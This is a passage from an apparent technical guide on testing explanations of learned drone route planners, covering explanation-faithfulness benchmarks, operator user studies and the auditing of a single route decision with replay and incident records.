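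The researchers also built a benchmark of 41 questions about three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One policy looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids fighting. For each explanation, a second language model writes five predictions. Each prediction gives an edited situation and the action the policy should take if the explanation is right. The benchmark then runs the policy and checks whether it takes that action. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions.

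| System | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| With explanation tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| With tools and a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| With tools and tests on the policy (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft hardly improved the score, while testing the claims more than doubled it. All the systems produced fluent text, so an operator could not have told them apart by the quality of the writing.

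A score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. The predictions differ from one explanation to the next, and an explanation with simpler claims may get easier tests. The language models that wrote and judged the explanations came from the same family, and no people took part. Each question took about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text) with claim testing and 14,900 without it, so this kind of check is better suited to reviewing a route before departure than to deciding whether to swerve during the trip.

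On three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than every other system, including FAX. It could probably guess from general knowledge what each model would do. When the researchers retrained each model without its most important input, the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the results table, or 0.68 according to the text.

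A drone company could make the same mistake. A language model has already learned that delivery drones should avoid crowds, so it might describe a sensible planner correctly without using any of the planner's data. A better test would include a planner with unusual priorities, such as one that gives energy far more weight than safety.

### Starting from a planner whose reasons are known

Another way to test an explanation method is to use it on a system whose workings the developer already knows. *XAI-Units* (Lee and Wong, 2025) provides small models for this purpose. Each has one known behaviour, such as two inputs that interact or cancel out, so the correct scores are known in advance.

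Maier and colleagues want a test object as complex as the systems people need to explain. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 game console in software so that gradient methods can run on it. Their version matches the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on all 64 supported games. Researchers can therefore compare an attribution with what the console's program does. So far they have given only a small demonstration with the joystick. Only the console's mechanism is known, so a neural network that plays the games would be as opaque as before.

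A developer can do something similar with our three routes by writing a planner that uses the cost formula directly. When comparing River against Direct, the explanation software should return −1.0 for distance, −0.5 for energy and +2.8 for safety. If it doesn't, the developer has no reason to trust it on a learned planner. The developer still has to run the other tests on the real network even if the software passes this one.

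### Flying River a thousand times

To test factual correctness, the developer simulates the chosen route and its foils (the alternatives it is compared with) many times, then compares the simulated value of each factor with the figure in the explanation. Simulating every route under the same winds and crowds makes the comparison more precise.

Estimating average distance and energy use takes relatively few flights. If River's energy use has a standard deviation of 9 Wh, 1,000 flights are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.6 Wh. Estimating the rate of safety events takes more flights because they are rare.

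Suppose 60 of 1,000 simulated River flights have one safety event each and the others have none. The estimated rate p is 0.06, and with n flights the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.06 ± 0.015

or about 0.045 to 0.075. The stated 0.03 is well outside this interval, so the explanation is factually incorrect.

The planner may still have chosen the right route. At 0.06 events, River's cost is 9.5 + 40 × 0.06 = 11.9, compared with 11.5 for Ridge. But Ridge has the lower cost only if River's rate is above 0.05 events, and 0.05 lies inside the interval. If River's true rate were 0.045, its cost would be 11.3, which is still lower than Ridge's.

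Telling 0.06 from 0.05 takes a margin below 0.01, which requires about 2,200 flights. Suppose the developer decides on 4,000 and finds 240 events. The interval is now about 0.053 to 0.067, so Ridge has the lower cost if its own figures hold. (The developer should fix the number of flights in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval clears 0.05 makes a false result more likely.)

Ridge's figures need the same test, since Ridge would lose its lead if it had more than 0.03 safety events per flight rather than the stated 0.02. If 4,000 Ridge flights have 80 events, as the estimate predicts, Ridge's lead over River is 0.4, with an interval of about 0.1 to 0.7.

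It is still unclear whether River is better than Direct. The two routes rank equally when River has 0.0625 events, and the interval still includes that value even after 4,000 flights. River's advantage over Direct was 1.3 in the explanation but is only about 0.1 with the simulated figure.

The explanation accurately reported the critic's estimate, but the estimate was wrong. Before retraining the critic, the developer should check whether it counts the same events as the simulator and whether its estimate is discounted. With γ at 0.95 and the risk spread evenly over ten steps, discounting would reduce the simulator's 0.06 to about 0.048, so it could not account for the critic's 0.03. Until the developer corrects the critic, the operator should see the simulated figure beside the planner's.

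### From the simulator to the field

If the critic was trained in the same simulator used to test it, the test can miss errors that come from the simulator. A simulator that leaves out people on the riverbank would produce too few safety events in both training and testing, so the critic's estimate of 0.03 would look correct even though it was too low. Simulated tests can show whether the critic learned the simulator's risks, but checking those risks against reality requires real flights.

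Checking energy use takes fairly few real flights. With the same standard deviation of 9 Wh, 25 flights give the average to within about 4 Wh. Checking safety takes many more. If 6 of the first 100 real River flights have an event, the 95% interval for the event rate is about 0.02 to 0.13, which includes both the critic's 0.03 and the simulator's 0.06. The quadrotor tested by He and colleagues reached its goal in 4 of 5 real flights, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 28% to 99%.

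The developer can learn more from a small number of flights by measuring something every flight produces, such as the closest distance to a person. If real drones pass closer to people than simulated ones do, the simulated number of safety events is probably too low. The developer should also repeat the faithfulness tests on recorded sensor data, because fog or low sun can produce depth images unlike any in the simulator.

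Another useful test is to vary the conditions that the simulator is most likely to get wrong and see whether the ranking holds. Without its tailwind, Ridge would total 12.3, so River would rank first again even at 11.9. Ridge therefore ranks first only if the tailwind is there on the day, which the operator can check with a wind reading before take-off.

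## Testing whether an explanation is adequate for the operator

An explanation can pass every test in the previous section, but the operator may still approve the wrong route. Suppose the planner proposes Ridge, with the correct explanation that Ridge is better than River only while the tailwind lasts, but the wind has since dropped. An operator may miss this condition if it is listed among a dozen sensor scores, and one who finds the explanation convincing may not check the wind reading. Tests of the planner can't reveal either problem, so the developer has to watch people use the explanation.

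### What researchers measure

| Measure | What the participant does | Closest real task |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation's clarity or usefulness | Deciding whether to use it at all |
| Next action | Predicts the planner's next move | Supervising a vehicle in motion |
| Goal or priorities | Identifies what the planner is trying to achieve | Debugging |
| Choice of planner | Picks the better or safer of two planners | Buying or releasing a planner |
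| Acceptance and rejection | Accepts good routes and rejects bad ones | Approving a route |
| Time and workload | Does any of these tasks against the clock or alongside other work | All of them |

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people do with an explanation, because ratings record only opinions. They still recommend collecting ratings, partly to check whether people's confidence matches their performance.

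They also point out that predicting the next action is easy to score, but researchers learn little from it when a task takes hundreds of actions. On River, a participant could predict almost every turn by assuming that the drone follows the water, without knowing why the planner avoided the town.

In another measure on their list, which is closer to the operator's problem, participants identify what would have to change for the planner to act differently, such as River's expected safety events rising above 0.05. But a good explanation of River should include that threshold, and participants could then repeat it without thinking.

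Asking the operator to accept or reject routes doesn't have this drawback, because the operator has to apply the explanation to a particular flight. Sukkerd and colleagues used a similar task when they asked people whether a robot's route was the best one for a given set of prices.

### Why ratings mislead

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared ratings with performance directly. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 people recruited online saw 16 situations, four with each type of explanation, and chose the agent's goal from the four options. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

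| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward forecast came last in the ratings but second in accuracy. (Its lead over guessing came mostly from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards.)

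Confidence was also a poor indicator of accuracy, except with the video, where accuracy generally rose with confidence. With the sentence, people answered correctly 20.8% of the time when they felt very confident and 28.6% when they felt unconfident, though each figure comes from fewer than 50 answers.

The saliency map used Puri and colleagues' score, which had helped chess players solve puzzles. The map probably failed here because the task was different. A map of what influenced one move can point a chess player to the right pieces, but it reveals little about a long-term goal. A developer therefore can't assume that an explanation tested for one job will work for another.

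An explanation's appearance can also affect how people rate it. Chen and colleagues suspect that people trusted a full list of a robot's moves more than a list of the critical ones because the longer list appeared to offer more support. Conversely, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a 20-person study in which a new summary of how several agents coordinate helped people answer questions correctly, but they showed only a limited preference for it over a flowchart-style display.

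### Experiments with decomposed rewards

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested decomposed rewards on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice before seeing it. One group got no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw a bar for each type of reward, and one saw both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

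People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The reward bars had a clear effect when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that the maps had an effect was weaker (p = 0.086).

Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for attacking its own side even when it would attack an enemy. The researchers traced the error to the training method, SARSA, whose estimates include random exploratory moves. A developer could use reward bars in the same way to find a fault that a planner's good performance hides.

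However, no group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and no explanation was best throughout. At three decision points, people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At one of these points, a person without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while someone with both tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong. Having both explanations also added more time than maps alone and bars alone did combined. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

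A developer who measured only the descriptions would therefore show operators everything, even though the predictions suggest that this could slow operators down and sometimes mislead them. Averaging over all the decisions would also hide the fact that everyone who had only the reward bars predicted one decision wrongly, because it depended on the agent's own health, which the maps showed more clearly. Developers testing a route planner should similarly break down the results by type of route.

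In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out important moments. They trained agents with different priorities and analysed answers from 127 people for a driving task and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without reward bars. They then judged which of two rewards an agent valued more, such as driving fast or changing lanes, or whether it was indifferent.

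Reward bars led to more correct answers in both tasks, while HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pac-Man. Combining them didn't improve the overall results, but it may have helped when two priorities were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes:

| Participants saw | Correct about this agent |
|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% |
| Important moments | 26% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% |
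| Important moments with reward bars | 55% |

The confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap considerably, so the extra benefit of choosing important moments is uncertain. Even the best group was wrong almost half the time.

Participants' satisfaction again did not match their performance. In Pac-Man, people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS were about as satisfied as those who saw reward bars, although they answered less accurately.

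Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited their task too well. Reading a priority from a chart is easier than recognising when that priority leads to a bad route. They also trained the agents with HRA, the scheme in which each critic assumes a different next action. The bars therefore matched what the agents computed but may have forecast the rewards poorly. Participants could still identify the priorities, so a user study can't replace the tests of accuracy.

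### Operators of several vehicles

The experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) is closer to route approval. Participants directed several types of unmanned vehicle through a computer interface, and a software agent recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as new intelligence. A route planner with no data about a crowd on the riverbank would make the same kind of mistake.

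Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Performance, trust and perceived usability increased with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Earlier experiments had found similar benefits, but also higher workload and slower responses. The result is encouraging for drone operators, who often have little time.

Researchers need to report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, however, because overall performance isn't enough to judge an explanation. If recommendations are right in five missions out of eight, someone who always accepts them will be correct 62.5% of the time without checking anything. Frequent errors may also have kept people alert, and a planner that is wrong on one flight in a hundred gives operators much less reason to check.

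*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) also measured how often operators verified the automation's advice. Our drone's software could record whether the operator opened the wind reading before approving Ridge. This would help separate operators who checked the route from those who accepted it without checking and happened to be right.

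The benefit of an explanation may also depend on how hard the task is. In *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019), people played a computer game in which they steered around software-controlled vehicles that followed right-of-way rules. Explanations of the rules improved performance significantly more when there were more rules to apply. A study that uses only easy routes could therefore find no benefit from an explanation that operators would need on difficult routes.

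Two recent experiments did not test whether trained drone operators can reject bad routes from a learned planner. Barr and colleagues found that their software adviser improved performance in simulated search and rescue, but it recommended actions rather than explaining them. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* tested four professional ship's officers, but with a planner that didn't learn.

### When explanations make people accept too much

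Over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. An explanation can cause it by giving every route a plausible justification. *XRL-Bench* warns that depending too much on human evaluation can favour persuasive explanations over transparent ones, since people tend to prefer simple explanations.

The invented figures below show how a study could favor the wrong explanation. The planner proposes 1,000 routes, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad.

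| Operators see | Good routes accepted | Bad routes rejected | Correct decisions | Bad routes flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route and factor totals | 75% | 60% | 735 | 40 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 35% | 845 | 65 |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 80% | 800 | 20 |

Operators make the most correct decisions with the persuasive explanation because most routes are good, but they also accept the most bad routes. The explanation mainly makes them more willing to accept whatever the planner proposes. This shows in the gap between their acceptance rates for good and bad routes, which is 35 percentage points without an explanation, 25 with the persuasive one and 60 with the informative one.

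Adding detail may not make an explanation adequate. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a US military report, examines how the amount of information affects complacency, the tendency to stop checking automated advice. Some researchers expect an inverted U, in which giving reasons helps operators up to a point, but further detail encourages them to accept the advice unchecked. A developer who is unsure how much to show should test a short explanation against a long one.

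Rejecting too many good routes is also a problem, because it delays deliveries and may lead operators to choose worse alternatives. An explanation that made operators suspicious of every route would seem to work very well in a study that included only bad routes.

### A study for the delivery drone

A company could test whether showing operators a comparison of the proposed route with its alternatives helps them approve flights by randomly assigning operators to two groups. The control group sees the proposed route with its distance, energy use and expected safety events. The explanation group also sees the comparison and the point at which the ranking of the routes would change. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without explanations because its results show how well people do unaided.

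Both groups see the same recommendation, so it can't account for a difference between them, but the extra figures shown to the explanation group could. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effects of additional information from those of recommendations for a similar reason. The company could add a third group that sees a plain table of all three routes. If this group does as well as the explanation group, the company doesn't need the explanatory text.

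Each operator judges 24 routes, of which 6 are bad, without knowing how many bad ones there are. The developer creates the bad routes deliberately and uses the simulator to confirm that each costs clearly more than the best alternative. Three examples are:

| Proposed route | Fault | True cost | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | A crowd raises the expected safety events to 0.08 | 12.7 | Ridge, 11.5 |
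| Ridge | The tailwind has gone | 12.3 | River, 10.7 |
| Direct | The planner uses a safety weight of 15 instead of 40 | 12.0 | River, 10.7 |

To detect each fault, operators in both groups need enough information, such as a crowd report with a risk estimate, a current wind reading and the company's stated priorities. Some good routes should look odd, such as Ridge on a day with a strong tailwind, because otherwise operators could do well by rejecting anything unusual. The developer should draw the routes from a larger pool, so that the result doesn't depend on six particular faults.

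The test could measure workload by having operators answer occasional alerts from another drone while they judge the routes. The software would record decision times and missed alerts, and operators would rate their workload and their confidence in each decision.

Before the study starts, the company should write down what counts as a pass. For example:

- The explanation group rejects at least 70% of the bad routes.
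- It rejects more of them than the control group, with a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero.
- Its acceptance rate for good routes is no more than 10 percentage points below the control group's.
- Its median decision time is under three minutes.

These limits are only a starting point, and a company flying over crowded areas should ask for more than 70%.

The number of operators depends on the size of the improvement the company wants to detect. Suppose it expects the control group to reject 60% of bad routes (p₁) and the explanation group 80% (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is roughly

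n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 ≈ 79

Six judgements by one operator aren't independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of bad routes per operator and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. If ρ is 0.2, the correction is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each group then needs about 158 judgements, which requires 27 operators per group, or 54 in total.

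If the explanation raises rejections only from 60% to 70%, the same calculation gives 118 operators per group. Showing each operator more routes helps only a little, because with ρ at 0.2 one operator's judgements are equivalent to at most five independent ones.

The check on good routes is less precise. With 27 operators per group and both groups accepting 80% of good routes, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 11 percentage points either way. The company would need more operators to be sure that the explanation doesn't make people reject many good routes.

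### From online volunteers to trained operators

Few drone companies can provide 54 operators for a test, so a developer may want to recruit volunteers online, as Towers et al. and Septon et al. did. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, most of the participants were experienced players of strategy games. None of the participants in these studies was responsible for a real flight.

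The finding that ratings are a poor substitute for performance probably applies to trained operators too, because it appeared in several tasks with different explanations. The size of an improvement is much less likely to be the same, because trained operators may understand wind and battery charge without help, which leaves less for the explanation to add. They may also know about options that the planner lacks, as the ship's officers did when they wanted to contact the other vessels.

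Towers and colleagues found that age, education and prior knowledge of AI or the game were poor predictors of accuracy, but all their participants were members of the public, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of professional training. The median participant also finished in 14 minutes, while an operator may see the same display every working day for years. An operator who reads the first explanation carefully might barely look at the five-hundredth, especially if the planner has been right every time.

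Volunteers are still useful for finding confusing wording and eliminating weak designs cheaply. Towers and colleagues recommend attention checks throughout such a study, because some people may click through without reading. The final decision should rest on tests with trained operators using the actual approval screen. If the display passes, the company could repeat the test after several months, or occasionally include a bad route in a training exercise, to see whether operators are still checking the routes.

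## Auditing one route decision from start to finish

Suppose a resident complains that a delivery drone passed close to people on the riverbank, and an auditor has to find out why the planner chose River. The auditor may be one of the company's engineers, because official investigators don't take every case. After an Amazon drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, the FAA opened an inquiry but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

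The company must first decide whether similar flights should continue during the audit, because flights that share a map or a planner can share its errors. On 1 October 2025, an Amazon drone hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, that had been standing for about two hours. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane's operator felt the impact at 9:49 and was still assessing it when a second drone hit the same crane. NTSB (2025) puts one of the two collisions at about 9:58, which would leave nine minutes between them. Neither account gives a cause.

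### The records an auditor needs

Nobody can recreate most of the evidence later, so the software has to save it when the planner chooses the route:

- the policy version, including the software that prepares its inputs
- the weights for distance, energy and safety on that flight
- the map, with temporary obstacles and airspace closures
- the wind forecast and the time of its issue
- the battery state at departure
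- the sensor inputs, at the rate at which the planner used them
- the estimate of each factor for each route
- the alternatives considered, and how the software found them
- any safety-filter override, with the proposed action and the actual one
- the explanation on the operator's screen, and the operator's response

The logging duties described earlier cover only part of this list. The objective weights belong on the list even if nobody at the company ever edits them. In *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the drone receives the balance between speed and signal coverage as an input, so the same network can control the drone on two missions with different priorities.

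An audit also needs the versions of software other than the policy. An Amazon MK30 drone crashed in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, lists the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. An auditor who had the route planner's version but no record of that update could easily miss such a cause.

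### What event recorders keep

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Each record has a date and time, and can include sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions, and a decision code with a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected".

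The draft would need additions for a route audit. The robot's version number, its battery level and the reason for a decision are optional. The draft has no field for rejected alternatives, although a manufacturer could record them in a field it defines itself. It suggests logging one camera image every ten seconds. The quadrotor that He and colleagues tested used ten new depth images a second, so the log would contain one in a hundred of the images it used to choose its turns.

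A full recorder overwrites its oldest records. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. A 30-second recording would include a swerve over the river but not the earlier choice of the River route at the depot, so the software should store route decisions separately.

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) adds the operator's behaviour to the list of what to record. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a log of a robot's internal states during its ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a program that reasons in explicit steps, but an auditor would need the methods in the earlier sections to interpret a neural network's internal states. The paper leaves open which data to keep, for how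 long, and how to protect privacy, which matters when a drone films people on a riverbank.

An investigation of a drone accident in Melbourne shows how gaps in the records limit the findings. In July 2023, 427 of the 500 drones in a light show ended up in the harbour after they met winds of more than twice their limit. They were following pre-programmed paths, not a learned policy. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) drew much of its evidence from a recording of the pilot's screen, but a status window covered the map, so the recording did not show where the drones went. Flight logs came only from drones that had stayed out of the water, at most 73 of the 500, and these may have met milder winds than the rest.

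The screen also kept showing "loiter", the pilot's last command, for most of the drones as they sank towards the water. Their motors could no longer hold them in place. An auditor with only the commands would conclude that the drones were hovering.

### Replaying the decision

The auditor loads the recorded version of the planner, gives it the recorded inputs and compares the result with the log. For our flight, the replay should choose River and reproduce the estimates of −5.0, −4.5 and −1.2. If it doesn't, part of the record is missing or wrong, and an explanation based on the replay would describe a different decision.

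Memory and randomness can both make a replay differ from the original decision. The University of Florida drone's network carries a memory from one step to the next, so an auditor would need that memory's contents or every input since take-off. Its policy also gives a probability for each action. If the software picks actions at random according to these probabilities, the auditor also needs the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of picks. Without the seed, the auditor can work out only how often the planner would have made the same choice.

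Recorded inputs are also of limited use once the auditor makes a change that alters the drone's route. If removing a crane from one depth image stops the drone from turning, all the later images come from positions it would not have reached, so the auditor needs a simulator to generate new ones.

A replay can succeed even if its inputs were wrong. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports the NTSB's findings on a 2024 holiday show in Orlando where a drone struck a seven-year-old boy. The flight area was 59 feet out of position, closer to the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the geofence, the drones' virtual boundary. A replay with the same coordinates would have put the show in the same wrong place.

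The auditor therefore has to compare the inputs with independent evidence. In Melbourne, investigators checked the drones' reported positions against security camera footage, which helped them rule out false satellite signals. Witnesses can help too. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers investigated a staged accident by interviewing the injured person and witnesses, then considering their testimony alongside the recorder's data. For River, the auditor could use the resident's account, photographs and readings from a nearby weather station.

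### Matching the question to a method

| Auditor's question | Method | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the policy make this choice? | Compare proposed and actual actions | Filter and operator overrides | Explaining a choice that the filter made |
| Why River and not Ridge? | Factor-by-factor differences | Estimates for both routes, weights | Errors that cancel in the total |
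| Was a better route available? | Search for alternatives, then simulate them | Map, wind, battery state | A weak foil flatters River |
| Which reading caused the swerve? | Feature attribution, then change the input and rerun | Sensor inputs, policy version, memory | The reference hides the cause |
| Were the figures right? | Repeated simulation and real flights | Conditions, definition of a safety event | The simulator shares the planner's error |
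| Does this happen on other flights? | Decision tree or graph, then a search of the logs | Many flights in varied conditions | Averages hide rare conditions |
| Could the operator have noticed? | Reconstruct the screen and interview the operator | Explanation shown, response, timing | Hindsight makes the warning look obvious |

The auditor should write down the method, the foil and any reference input before running the analysis, to avoid trying several and keeping the most convenient result. The auditor should then run the accuracy tests described earlier on the explanation of this particular decision. The Florida researchers suggest logging their drone's gate values for audits, but an auditor could use a sudden rise in the wind gate only to choose which moment to test.

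### Locating the fault

To find the fault, the auditor corrects one part of the decision at a time and checks whether the result changes:

1. For the inputs, replace the recorded values with the best independent account of the conditions, and rerun the planner.
2. For the critic, restore the original inputs, replace its estimates with simulated figures, and add up the costs again.
3. For the weights, use the company's written priorities instead, and add up the costs again.
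4. For the policy, check whether it took the route with the lowest cost according to the planner's own estimates and weights.
5. For the display, compare the operator's screen with the log, and check whether it contained enough to reject the route.

Two small errors may change the route choice only in combination. Suppose River's cost is calculated as 10.7 and Ridge's as 11.5, but River's true rate of safety events is 0.045 and Ridge needs 78 Wh instead of 84. Correcting only River's rate raises its cost to 11.3, and correcting only Ridge's energy use lowers its cost to 11.2, so River still ranks first after either correction alone. With both corrections, Ridge ranks first. An auditor who finds no single cause should therefore test pairs of errors.

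A display can be inadequate even when its figures are correct. In Melbourne, the control software displayed the wind speed but gave no alert when it passed the limit, and neither pilot knew that the readout existed. The pilot in command said they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed it. This pilot knew the wind management plan but didn't know that it included the option of sending up a weather drone first, which was missing from an earlier version. The show's paperwork did not state which version was attached. A company should therefore record the version of the operator's instructions as well.

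### What the audit of River finds

The replay reproduces the choice of River at a cost of 10.7, with no filter override. The recorded wind and battery charge match the independent evidence. However, the simulations described earlier produced about 0.06 safety events per flight on River, while the planner had estimated 0.03. Correcting this estimate alone puts Ridge first, so the auditor can report that the planner chose River because it underestimated the rate of safety events there. The display showed the planner's figure correctly, and nothing on it would have alerted the operator to the error.

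This finding holds only if the planner chose by adding up its critics' estimates. If a separate actor made the choice, the auditor would have to retrain that actor with a corrected critic to see whether the choice changes.

The finding is not a reason to raise the safety weight. With the wrong estimate, the weight would have to exceed 120 before the planner chose Ridge, and a weight that high would distort its choices everywhere else. With the corrected estimate, the planner would not choose River at any safety weight. It would choose Direct below about 34 and Ridge above that, provided Direct's estimate is right. The present weight of 40 is fairly close to that switching point, so the company should check that it can defend 40 over 30.

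Before retraining, the developer needs to know where the error comes from. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 simulated River flights had a crowd on the riverbank, and that 180 of the 240 safety events happened on those flights. The safety event rate is then 0.18 with a crowd and 0.02 without, and River's cost is 16.7 on crowded days and 10.3 on quiet ones. A critic retrained to give 0.06 every day would be right on average, but the planner would avoid River even when it was the best route.

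If none of the planner's inputs reveals a crowd, more training can't teach it to recognize one, so the company has to add an input that does. If the planner already has such an input, the training flights probably included too few crowds. After retraining, the developer should replay the questioned departure along with a large sample of old ones to find out where else the new version chooses differently.

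The auditor can also search for past flights that the error affected. Changing 0.03 to 0.06 adds 1.2 to River's cost, so River would have ranked below the runner-up on any flight where its lead was less than 1.2. For days with a known crowd, the correction is 6.0. Other waterside routes need their own simulations, because the same critic may underestimate their costs too.

Such errors add up in a large fleet. Amazon's drones carry nearly 6,000 packages a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. If a tenth of the flights in a fleet making 6,000 a day had River's error, the fleet would have about 18 more safety events a day than its planner predicted. Until the new version is ready, the company could block River on crowded days. The software should log each block as an override.

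### When records are missing

If the log contains only River, the auditor can rerun the same version and search for alternatives. The rerun shows that Ridge would have scored 11.5, but not that the planner evaluated Ridge that day or that the operator saw it. If the map is also missing, the auditor can't rule out that a temporary closure had made Ridge unavailable.

A missing version number is more harmful because a replay can appear to succeed even when it uses the wrong version. Suppose the company has since retrained the planner, and the new version estimates 0.045 safety events for River. It still chooses River, at 11.3 against 11.5 for Ridge. The replay chooses the route that was flown, but the auditor would wrongly conclude that the original planner had used an estimate of 0.045 instead of 0.03.

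Without either record, the auditor can still show by simulation that River was riskier than Ridge, but cannot determine why the planner chose River. The planner may have underestimated the risk, given safety a low weight or never evaluated Ridge, and all three would have produced the same flight.

An explanation generated after the flight is weaker evidence than one recorded at the time, because several explanations can fit the same flight and a person who already knows about the complaint may pick the most favourable one without meaning to. Saving the explanation before take-off fixes the figures and the foil (the alternative used for comparison) before anyone knows the outcome. It also records what was on the operator's screen, which replaying the planner cannot establish.

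A recorded explanation can still be wrong, because a log entry such as "obstacle detected" is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. The best evidence is a recorded explanation whose figures match an exact replay and whose reasons pass the accuracy tests. If only the replay is available, the auditor should label the explanation a reconstruction and list the planner version and inputs used to produce it.
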